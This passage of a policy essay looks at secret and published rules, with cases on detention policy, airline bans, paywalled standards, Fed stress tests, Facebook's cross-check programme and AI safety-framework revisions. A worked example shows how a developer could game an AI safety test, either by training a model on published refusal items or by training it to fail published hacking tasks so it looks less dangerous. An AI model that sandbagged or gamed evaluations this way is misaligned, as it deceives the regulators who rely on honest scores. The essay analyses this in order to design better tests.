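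Milner did not get the maps from this decision, because the Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider the seventh exemption. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the Navy had "a fair argument" under that exemption.

### Lumba and the hidden detention policy

In April 2006 the public learned that the British government had released 1,013 foreign prisoners without first considering whether to deport them. Its published policy had long favoured releasing people while they awaited a deportation decision or removal, unless there were strong grounds to detain them. After the scandal the government secretly adopted a near-total ban on releasing foreign prisoners, but left the old policy in print.

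Officials applied the ban with almost no regard for individual circumstances. In September 2007 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, told the prime minister that they were applying it "regardless of whether removal can be achieved". They released only 15 foreign prisoners from detention between December 2006 and July 2008. Lord Dyson wrote the lead judgment when the case reached the Supreme Court, and New Law Journal quotes him on the "clear evidence" that caseworkers had orders to conceal the true reason for detention. Officials in Kostroma had received similar orders in 1961.

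Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, had served a sentence for wounding, and Kadian Mighty, from Jamaica, had served one for a drug offence. Officials detained Lumba for almost 56 months and Mighty for a little over two years. Both sued, and the UK Supreme Court decided their case in *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011).

All nine justices held that the secret policy was unlawful. Officials must follow their published policy unless they have a good reason to depart from it, and they may not apply any policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. Dyson added that people have a right to know the policy officials are applying to them, so the government must publish whatever a person "needs to know in order to make informed and meaningful representations" before the decision.

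From November 2007, for example, caseworkers had an unpublished list of offences that ruled out release. If a caseworker put a prisoner's conviction in the wrong category, the prisoner could have corrected the mistake only if he knew about the list. Dyson's test would require the government to publish it. The test does not cover drafts or details that make no difference to the decision, and Dyson accepted that compelling reasons, such as national security, could justify keeping some policies secret.

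The justices disagreed about whether the secret policy made the detention itself unlawful. Lower courts had found that Lumba and Mighty were so likely to abscond or reoffend that officials would have detained them under the published policy too, so the government argued that the secret policy had made no difference. Six justices rejected this argument. A claimant for false imprisonment has to prove only that the defendant detained him, and the defendant must then show that the detention was lawful. Officials had used an unlawful policy, and Dyson wrote that the law "does not permit history to be rewritten" by asking what they would have done under a lawful one.

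A majority did consider that question when it set the damages. Compensation is meant to put people in the position they would have been in without the wrong, and the two men would have been detained anyway, so the Court awarded each of them £1. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, three justices would have awarded more to mark how serious the wrong was, but none supported exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer.

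A prisoner whom the published policy would have freed could expect substantial damages, but a government may keep its policy secret for two years and pay almost nothing to the people it could have detained anyway. This difference is fair as compensation, but it limits how far damages can discourage secrecy. The people who receive almost nothing may also be the most likely to sue, because they spend the longest in detention.

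The Supreme Court held that the government could normally detain foreign prisoners, provided that officials considered each case and held people only for a reasonable time while actually trying to deport them. The ruling therefore did not require a more lenient policy. The government had published a presumption of detention in September 2008 and dropped it after losing in the High Court, but under the Supreme Court's ruling it could lawfully have published much the same policy again in slightly different words.

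### Heinrich and the tennis racquets

On 25 September 2005 staff at Vienna airport ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane because he had tennis racquets in his hand luggage. A European regulation of 2002 had a public list of banned items, which included clubs, baseball bats "or similar instruments". The European Commission adopted more detailed rules in 2003 in an annex that it never published. The Austrian authorities treated the racquets as forbidden under the annex, and Heinrich asked an Austrian tribunal to declare their actions illegal.

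The tribunal asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether an unpublished rule could bind anyone. The court ruled that the annex had no binding force in so far as it was meant to impose obligations on individuals, according to its press release on the judgment, *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009). The Soviet ruling of 1990 had a similar effect on secret restrictions, but it gave agencies three months to publish them.

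Because the Commission had not published the annex, the judges could not rule that it had changed the list of banned items. They had to infer that it probably had from the introduction to a later amendment. The same introduction emphasised that passengers needed clear information about what they could not bring on board.

The 2002 regulation allowed the Commission to keep some security measures secret, including tests for screening equipment, sensitive procedures and the criteria for exempting someone from a check, but not the list of banned items. According to the European Court of Justice's *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), if the annex had changed the list, the regulation containing the annex would have been invalid for that reason.

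The ruling protects companies as well as individuals. If the Commission adopted an unpublished regulation setting a minimum number of tests for an AI model, it could not enforce that number against a developer. But an agency with a broad published rule can often reach the same result without citing the secret one. An official could still decide, under the published AI Act, that a particular company had done too few tests. Airport staff might likewise have argued that a tennis racquet was a "similar instrument" to a baseball bat.

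### Public.Resource.Org and standards behind a paywall

A rule can also be hard to get hold of because a private organisation sells it. EU product laws often state a general requirement, such as that a toy must be safe, and leave the details to "harmonised standards", which private bodies including CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, officials presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The reference is free to read, but a company usually has to buy the standard itself.

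In 2018 two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld its decision (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024 the European Court of Justice overturned the refusal. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the central reason was that the standards' legal effects make them part of EU law, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

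The ruling left the copyright in place, as CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) emphasised the same day. Readers gained a right to obtain the text from the Commission on request, but the standards bodies may still be able to sell it. The Court also did not hold that a standard has no legal effect until it appears in full in the official journal, although it had held this for the annex in Heinrich's case.

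LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards* (2024) concludes that the reasoning extends to other standards that are mandatory or create a presumption of compliance. The AI Act relies on the same system. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to explain how a developer can meet such requirements. A developer may choose another method, but must then prove compliance without the presumption.

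CEN and CENELEC have been working on these standards since 2023 and missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first major draft, on how developers should manage quality, for public comment. They also shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard creates the presumption only after the Commission assesses it and publishes the reference. The Court's reasoning clearly applies from that point, when the standard gains its legal effect. It is less helpful to someone who wants to read a draft while it can still be changed.

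With access to the finished text, a rejected job applicant could find out what testing the standard requires, and a small developer could decide whether to follow it before paying for a copy. But a standard may require a developer to choose and document a suitable error rate without giving a number. The important decision would then be recorded in the developer's own files, and the judgment does not give the public access to those.

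### Where these rulings stop

These duties apply only to public bodies. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and the EU's law on access to documents covers EU institutions. The Midas Project could not use either to get OpenAI's internal notes on its safety framework. If a company gives such notes to an American agency, the agency may be able to withhold them as confidential business information.

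*Public.Resource.Org* comes closest to covering private rules, since private bodies wrote the standards. But the two groups asked the Commission for its copies, and the standards mattered to every company selling the products they covered. A company's memo on its own framework has no such effect. California law does not presume that a developer who follows a private memo has kept to its published framework. A model report in the AI Office's files describes one company's product and sets no rule for others, so the argument for releasing it would be weaker than for a standard.

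Unwritten practice is also difficult to uncover through the courts. After *Sears*, an agency must release certain instructions it has written down, but it can still give others by telephone. The two Soviet priests who protested in 1965 complained of such oral orders. A request for documents about the AI Office's private talks with companies might produce some notes, or nothing.

The British approach is somewhat better here. Caseworkers had no formal written guidance on the secret detention policy for its first nineteen months, but Dyson still found that the policy existed then, based on how few people officials had released and what the home secretary had told the prime minister. A court can therefore hold a government responsible for a practice it never wrote down as an instruction, if someone produces evidence of it.

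That evidence appeared only in May 2008, when the government revealed the policy, two years after adopting it and after a judge had decided another detainee's case. Until then, a detainee who read the published policy would reasonably have thought his caseworker had made a mistake.

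## Which parts of a rule can reasonably stay secret

Even the courts that ruled against secret rules accepted that officials could keep some things private, such as tests for airport screening equipment or policies that bear on national security. Two arguments for secrecy unrelated to national security are that hidden leniency may let the law be both strict and merciful, and that a test may stop working once people know what is in it.

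### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Meir Dan-Cohen, a law professor at Berkeley, developed the argument about leniency in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He began with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law against theft contains two commands, one to everybody not to steal and one to the judge to punish whoever does. Dan-Cohen called the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. He argued that a lawmaker may have good reasons to make them different, though many legal theorists had assumed that one simply follows from the other.

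He asked readers to imagine the public in one soundproof room and officials in another, with the lawmaker sending separate messages to each, and called this "acoustic separation". Suppose a gang threatens a man until he helps with a robbery. If the law openly excuses people who act under duress, others may give in to threats more easily. If the law doesn't excuse duress, it punishes people for doing what the judge might have done too. With soundproof rooms, the lawmaker can tell the public never to rob anyone and tell judges to excuse the man.

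Real societies have some of this separation, because most people do not read court judgments. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide for law students, describes how judges could create it by stating boldly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excusing some ignorant defendants in technical language about their state of mind.

The argument works best when the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, since people rarely complain about escaping a punishment they expected. The Soviet instruction of 1961 and the British detention policy were both harsher than the published rules, so the argument does little to justify either.

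A closer parallel in AI is the marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer reconsider its precautions after a competitor releases a dangerous model. If the EU's AI Office published exactly when it would accept this, developers might plan for those circumstances. Keeping them vague gives developers more reason to keep their precautions and still lets the office be lenient in a hard case. But that leniency exposes the public to added risk and takes business from a competitor that kept its own precautions.

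Dan-Cohen also saw that people might work out a hidden rule from the pattern of decisions. The EU's safety rules cover only five to fifteen companies, whose lawyers would probably do so quickly, and a newcomer would learn the rule last. Hidden leniency can also fail to reach the people it is meant for. A defendant who has never heard of the duress defence, for example, may not think to tell her lawyer that she was threatened.

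One can also object on moral grounds that the lawmaker is deliberately misleading the public about the law. Dan-Cohen did not claim to have answered this objection. He thought the practice was compatible with the rule of law, but added that this did not make it legitimate.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

A company that knows how officials will test it can prepare for the test without reducing the danger the test is meant to detect. American bank regulators have argued about this for years, because the Federal Reserve long kept an important test partly secret and has now published it.

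Every year the Fed invents a severe recession and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in it. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Fed feeds the scenario and the bank's own data into 21 component models, which project the bank's results over nine quarters. Since 2020 the projected loss of capital has helped set the bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital it has to hold. A bank that does well in the test can therefore pay more to its shareholders.

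Banks already knew a good deal about the Federal Reserve's stress test. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the Federal Reserve published the scenario each February and every bank's results each June. In 2019 it agreed to add ranges of loss rates and the losses its models predicted on made-up loan portfolios (Federal Reserve, 2019). It withheld the full equations, so banks could only estimate their results.

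Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former head of supervision, has made the fullest case for withholding them. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He wrote that in the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the Fed's test. These "macro hedges" cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little real protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew once a recession began.

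The banks did this while the full models were still secret, so secrecy had not prevented gaming, and supervisors had to deal with the hedges separately. But publishing the equations would let banks game the models more precisely. Suppose a bank expects to lose 4 percent on a certain kind of loan and discovers that the Fed's model predicts only 2 percent. It can buy more of those loans and hold too little capital against them. If other banks do the same, they will all be exposed to the same error in the model.

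Barr also argued that a predictable test makes banks less careful. They may hold less spare capital and put less effort into finding their own risks. He noted that before the 2008 crisis, the official test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had become formulaic and missed their growing risks. An AI developer could likewise pass a known set of tests and stop looking for dangers the tests do not cover.

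The banks had a serious argument for disclosure. The models helped determine how much capital they had to hold, and a bank cannot effectively dispute a calculation without seeing it. In December 2024 their trade associations sued. The Fed announced the same month that it would seek public comment on the models, and in October 2025 it released the equations, variables and coefficients with its proposal. It argued that academics and other outsiders could help improve the models, and that banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital.

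Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that the Fed should have asked whether disclosure was a good idea before disclosing everything, since it could not make its stress-test models secret again. He expected banks to complain about the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements and ignore the parts that underestimated risk, so answering their complaints would weaken the test over time.

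He also criticised changes to the models. Three of the changes would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in 2024 or 2025, although the Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of this. Any such loosening comes from the new equations, not from publishing them.

The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The vote was 6–1, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Barr cast the only vote against, according to Bao's *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 Votes to 1*, an article in Chinese. The Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the worse result,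 which should make it harder to pass by hedging against one expected shock.

It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. In February 2026 the Fed left capital buffers unchanged until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because this left banks with outdated requirements while the Fed went through the comment process. In the June test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). But the frozen buffers gave banks less reason than usual to game the test, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards.

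Barr's own solution was for the Fed to set capital requirements with a published formula instead of the secret test, and to use the test only to find weaknesses. He admitted that a general formula would fit individual banks less well. The arrangement would still suit AI regulation in some cases. Officials would use a secret test to choose which models to examine more closely, and a published rule to decide whether a developer may release them.

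### Models that have already seen the test

AI models can learn the answers to a test even if nobody intends them to. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and that text may include the test. Researchers call this contamination.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the main tests of how well models write software. Its 500 problems all came from public open-source projects. For each one, a model had to fix a fault in the code without seeing the checks that would grade its answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the checks rejected correct answers, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

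OpenAI had one model question three others about the test: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. In another case, a check required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not clearly mention. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes and solved the task.

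*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much such exposure can raise scores. The researchers trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of the questions from six tests. It averaged 53.3 percent on those tests, compared with 42.5 percent for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The score rose from 21.7 to 40 percent on one mathematics test but did not change on another.

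The problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 tests and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, could reproduce whole questions and reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the rankings changed.

Publication does not always have this effect. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private questions of the same test and found almost the same ranking on both (correlation about 0.97). No configuration did suspiciously well on the public set. But the test was new, so the models had probably had little chance to learn the public questions.

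### A worked example

Suppose a regulator uses a bank of 1,000 dangerous requests to test whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. To pass, the model must refuse at least 75 percent of them. It refuses only 70 percent of requests it has never seen, so it should fail.

The regulator then publishes some of the requests, and the developer trains the model until it refuses all of them, while its refusal rate on the rest stays at 0.7. If *p* is the share of requests published, the expected score is *p* + 0.7(1 − *p*).

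| Share of items published | Passed from memory | Passed among unseen items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| 20% | 200 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 76% |
| 100% | 1,000 of 1,000 | None left | 100% |

If a fifth of the test items are published, the model passes even though it is no better at refusing new requests. If all of them are published, even a model that refuses only 10 percent of new requests would score 100. This assumes perfect memorisation, which is a strong assumption because the small model in the training experiment closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, but a model just below the pass mark would need only a few more points to pass.

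A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model can solve 70 percent of the hacking tasks but its developer trains it to fail the published fifth of them, it scores 56 percent and looks less dangerous than it is.

The regulator could catch the first developer by comparing results on the published and unpublished requests, since a model that passes all of the published ones but only 70 percent of the others has obviously practised on the published ones. It could also publish examples that do not count towards the score. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, does roughly this, with a private set of questions, a public table of results and a few sample items.

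Now suppose the regulator publishes only the 75 percent pass mark. The developer learns how far short the model falls, but the model's expected score is still 70 percent. To raise that score, the developer has to make the model better at refusing dangerous requests in general, which is what the regulator wants.

Developers can still game a known pass mark to some extent. If each attempt uses only 100 new requests, the model will reach 75 by luck about one time in six. A developer that can try five times and report its best result has almost a 60 percent chance of passing. With 1,000 new requests per attempt, the model would almost never pass by luck. A developer can also stop improving the model at 76 percent, or submit a more cautious version than the one it plans to release. Regulators can prevent most of this by using longer tests, counting every attempt and checking the released version.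 Hiding the pass mark would not stop a developer from trying repeatedly, and it would make planning harder for honest developers.

### Criterion, threshold, items, findings and outcome

Officials who want to keep "the test" secret may mean the criterion (what the test measures), the threshold (the result that triggers a consequence), the items (the actual questions or tasks), the findings (what testers learn about a particular model), or the outcome (what officials decide).

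| Part | In the example | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The model must refuse to help with cyberattacks | Publish |
| Threshold | 75 percent | Publish, with limits on repeated attempts |
| Items | The 1,000 requests | Withhold while in use, publish once retired |
| Findings | The wordings that got past the model's refusals | Tell the developer, and withhold dangerous details from others |
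| Outcome | The model failed | Publish, with a delay if there is an urgent danger |

The American export controls that De Mooy recommends as a model have a published threshold and a classified method. Companies design products to fit such limits. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips could exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with slower connections that put it under the limit. The government tightened the rule a year later. Because the limit was public, everyone could see what Nvidia had done and argue about whether the rule was too weak. If the limit had been secret, Nvidia would have had to ask officials about each design, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the limit was badly chosen or officials had made an exception.

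The classified benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 covers both the items and the threshold, but the case for hiding the items is much stronger. The Fed's models are harder to categorize. They are a scoring method, but publishing their equations along with the scenario has much the same effect as publishing the items, because a bank could then calculate its result in advance.

Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from finding the faulty ones. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later audited the 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30 percent were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some checks required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete answers. A regulator's secret test could have the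 same faults, and a developer that failed would not know that its model had been right. Independent experts could check the items under a confidentiality agreement, and the regulator could publish old items when it replaced them.

De Mooy would similarly let the government classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or result of a review. A description of how a model broke into a power company's network might help an attacker, but knowing that officials delayed the model's release by 20 days probably would not.

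Publishing the results of the first bank stress test calmed investors, although bank regulators often argue that publishing bad news could cause a panic. In May 2009 the government announced the results for 19 large financial institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Barr recalls that bank shares recovered, and nine of the ten found private money within six months. Investors had feared worse, and they knew the government was ready to provide capital. A regulator that publishes a failed AI safety test would similarly do well to explain what happens next, such as whether customers can keep using the model.

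### Whether confidentiality makes companies candid

The OCC says that banks would be less frank with examiners if their exchanges became public, and AI companies can make the same argument. An engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers will probably say so more readily in a private meeting than in a document that journalists and opposing lawyers can read. Companies have some reason for caution, because in February 2026 critics used OpenAI's published explanation of its safety framework to accuse the company of breaking the law.

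But companies also have reasons not to be frank in private. Under the Fed's 2025 proposal, one model would have relied on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses. Barr expected this to encourage banks to make more optimistic estimates, because more favorable projections would mean lower capital requirements. Banks would have that incentive even if nobody outside the Fed saw the figures. A developer talking privately to the AI Office also knows that the office can fine it.

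Regulators can learn some things without a company's candour. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Fed collects detailed data on banks' loans. Confidentiality probably helps most with problems that officials do not yet know to ask about, such as an odd result that a company's researchers cannot explain. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate because officials cannot count the problems that companies never disclosed.

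Companies also sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts in public. OpenAI published evidence that its model had seen answers to SWE-bench Verified, but it showed the same about Anthropic's and Google's models, so the admission put it at little disadvantage.

Even where the argument for secrecy is right, it justifies withholding what a company tells officials but not the rule they apply to the company. Suppose a regulator sets the pass mark at 75 percent after a developer tells it in confidence that its best model cannot reach 80. The regulator could publish the pass mark and keep the conversation private, although the public would have good reason to ask why the mark was not 80.

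## What changed where hidden rules were published

In May 2017 the Guardian printed extracts from more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts that Facebook had written for its moderators. The company's public "community standards" were fairly general, and the manuals supplied the detail. For example, moderators had to delete a call to shoot President Trump, because heads of state were in a protected category. They could leave up a crude remark about how to break a woman's neck, because Facebook did not consider it a credible threat.

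In April 2018 Facebook published its internal guidelines and began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts. Users could now tell the company which rule it had misapplied. In 1975 Soviet believers gained a text they could quote, but they did not regain the right to appeal when officials closed a church.

Moderators were still working from other instructions that Facebook had not published. In December 2018 the New York Times described more than 1,400 pages of them, many in slides and spreadsheets. A paperwork error had let an extremist group in Myanmar stay on the site for months.

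### Facebook's programme for prominent users

Readers of the 2018 guidelines could learn which posts broke Facebook's rules, but not how differently the company enforced them against prominent people. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in September 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Under a programme called cross-check, Facebook kept lists of politicians, celebrities, business partners and others. When a post by someone on a list seemed to break the rules, Facebook left it up until more reviewers had looked at it, whereas it usually removed an ordinary user's post at once.

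People outside Facebook already knew that it had a cross-check programme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*, but they did not know its scale. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the programme included millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down. Facebook's own reviewers had objected in 2019, writing in a confidential document that "we are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*.

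Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, asked its Oversight Board for advice. Meta funds the board, which reviews its moderation decisions independently. Meta had a reasonable argument for some kind of second check. It told the board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. A second review could catch some of the worst, such as deleting a journalist's evidence of a war crime.

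The board concluded in December 2022 that the programme served Meta's business interests more than this purpose. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but the route onto the list was less clear for journalists and civil society groups. Reviewers who could apply all of Meta's exceptions handled listed users' posts but seldom those of ordinary users. Meta took more than five days on average to decide about a listed user's post, so a false claim about where to vote, posted on the Friday before a Tuesday election, could have stayed up until the polls had closed.

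The board also found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its normal process. Meta had therefore made an exception to its published rules for years without being able to show that the exception worked.

### What Meta changed

According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the board made 32 numbered, non-binding recommendations. By its own labels, Meta accepted 11 fully and 15 in part, refused five and left one under study. These labels sometimes overstate what Meta agreed to do. For example, Meta marked a recommendation to give outside researchers access to unpublished data as "Implementing Fully", but promised only to "evaluate possible solutions".

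It did publish the categories of users on its lists, and it promised to clear the backlog of reviews. It also agreed to publish each year how many accounts had "technical corrections", which automatically block certain kinds of enforcement. This will show how common these exceptions are, though not who gets them.

Meta refused to mark the protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract attackers and false reports. That is a good reason not to mark a little-known human rights activist's account, but the board had asked for compulsory marking only for groups such as state officials, political candidates, media organisations and business partners. A head of government's account is already an obvious target. Meta also kept some of its detailed criteria private because people might manipulate them to get onto a list.

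Meta gave no such reason for refusing to publish how many people saw harmful posts during the delays. It said only that it already reported the overall prevalence of harmful content and had no plans to share this figure. Without that figure, outsiders can see that Meta changed its procedures but can't tell whether the delays now do less harm.

### Scoring what AI companies disclose

Since 2023 researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared AI companies' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public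 sources.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. They settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall as a decline in transparency, but the researchers had also made the test harder, keeping only nine of the 100 items the same. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The 2024 reports had contained a good deal of information that companies had never published before.

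Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The 17-point drop is still a poor measure of how much less the average company disclosed.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk tests when they released the models. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and only three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked, so readers often had no way to judge the safeguards a company claimed to have.

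IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list. But IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, and a competitor that spends far more may have more to lose by describing its methods.

These scores measure what companies publish, not what they do. Seven companies earned a point for publishing the level of risk at which they would act, for instance by withholding a model. They would keep the point even if they later ignored that level. A company that had excellent safeguards but published nothing would score zero on the same item.

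### Scoring companies against their promises

A stricter approach starts with what a company promised. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence that each company had acted on them.

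The average company satisfied 53 percent of the items. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, did worst with 13 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

The researchers used only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, so these figures do not show the share of promises that companies kept. Companies had promised to report publicly on only some of their commitments. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods private got no points for doing so. Some companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make any.

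The score can also overstate how well a company protects people. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of some abuse. Researchers limited to companies' own publications also could not have found Meta's internal chatbot standards, which Reuters revealed eight months after the cut-off date.

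The two researchers scoring the promises agreed on only 76 percent of their initial scores, partly because the wording of promises such as "protecting children" left it unclear what a company had to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success. They also suggest that companies report on each commitment after six months. A company would then have to explain its interpretation before a dispute arose.

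### Changes to published safety frameworks

Publishing a rule also helps less if readers don't notice when it changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company had disclosed its changes in an announcement or changelog.

Suppose a company changes ten commitments. Its announcement describes four properly, covers three more only by saying that the company has updated its testing rules, and leaves out the last three. On Zhu's strict measure, six of the ten changes are "silent". On his lenient measure, only the three omitted changes are, because readers had a hint about the three covered vaguely.

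In the eight revisions that companies explained in some way, they made 64 percent of the important changes silently by the strict measure and 30 percent by the lenient one. Zhu also traced four revisions that xAI had not explained at all. Across all 12, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, they made 70 percent of the weakening changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the strengthening ones.

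Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by whether a model could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have reached the level under the old text, but the company could now argue that doubling was not substantial enough.

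Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to justify important changes to their frameworks. On the strict measure, 60 percent of changes were silent in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it helped. This is not very surprising, since a company can give an honest reason for revising its framework without listing what it revised.

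Zhu proposes requiring companies to also list each important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy showing every edit would meet much of this requirement. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 important changes. Anthropic's long explanation of that revision left out 27 of those changes entirely.

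A patient reader with both versions can usually find a silent change, so it is not necessarily secret. But companies also replaced nine files without changing their version numbers, and two of the replacements contained important changes. Readers could therefore have different texts with the same name, as Soviet readers did when the 1971 lawbook printed the amended version of the "1929 law".

The exact percentages may be unreliable because Zhu used AI models for most of the initial classification and all the independent checks, so no second person tested his judgements. The models' classifications differed most on whether an announcement had described a change fully or only hinted at it. The finding that most changes weakened commitments held up better when other models repeated the work.

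Zhu studied companies' promises rather than their conduct. A company can weaken a promise and still run the same tests, or keep the wording and quietly stop testing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly says that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions but doesn't verify compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on reporters, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

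### Comparing disclosure measures

Each of the main ways to expose hidden rules leaves something out.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The text of a rule | Other instructions, exceptions and actual practice |
| Public list of unpublished guidance | That a document exists, with its date and subject | What the document contains |
| Redaction with reasons | Where text is missing and why | The missing text, and any document the duty does not cover |
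| Log of waivers | When someone set a rule aside, and for what reason | Exceptions that nobody records as waivers |
| Confidential access for auditors or legislators | Whether someone outside the organisation found a problem | The evidence, and often the conclusion too |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows and is willing to report | Anything nobody reports or the authorities keep private |

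Publishing a list of unpublished guidance imposes little burden and lets people know what to ask for. In the Protect Democracy case, for example, the US government's index of withheld records showed when officials had begun clearing customers for early access but revealed none of the framework's text.

Agencies do not always obey such duties. American law requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress, and many guidance documents count as rules. In 2018 the Republican staff of a House committee found that agencies had issued more than 13,000 guidance documents since 2008 and sent fewer than 200 of them to Congress. Some of the documents probably did not qualify as rules, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

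An executive order of October 2019 gave agencies a stronger incentive to publish. They had to put their guidance in a searchable online database and could no longer rely on anything they left out. The order resembled the Soviet lapse rule of 1990, but it also let citizens look up what was still in force. An official could still follow a lapsed memo, but anyone who learned of the memo could show that it no longer counted. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before it had been in effect long enough to be a good test.

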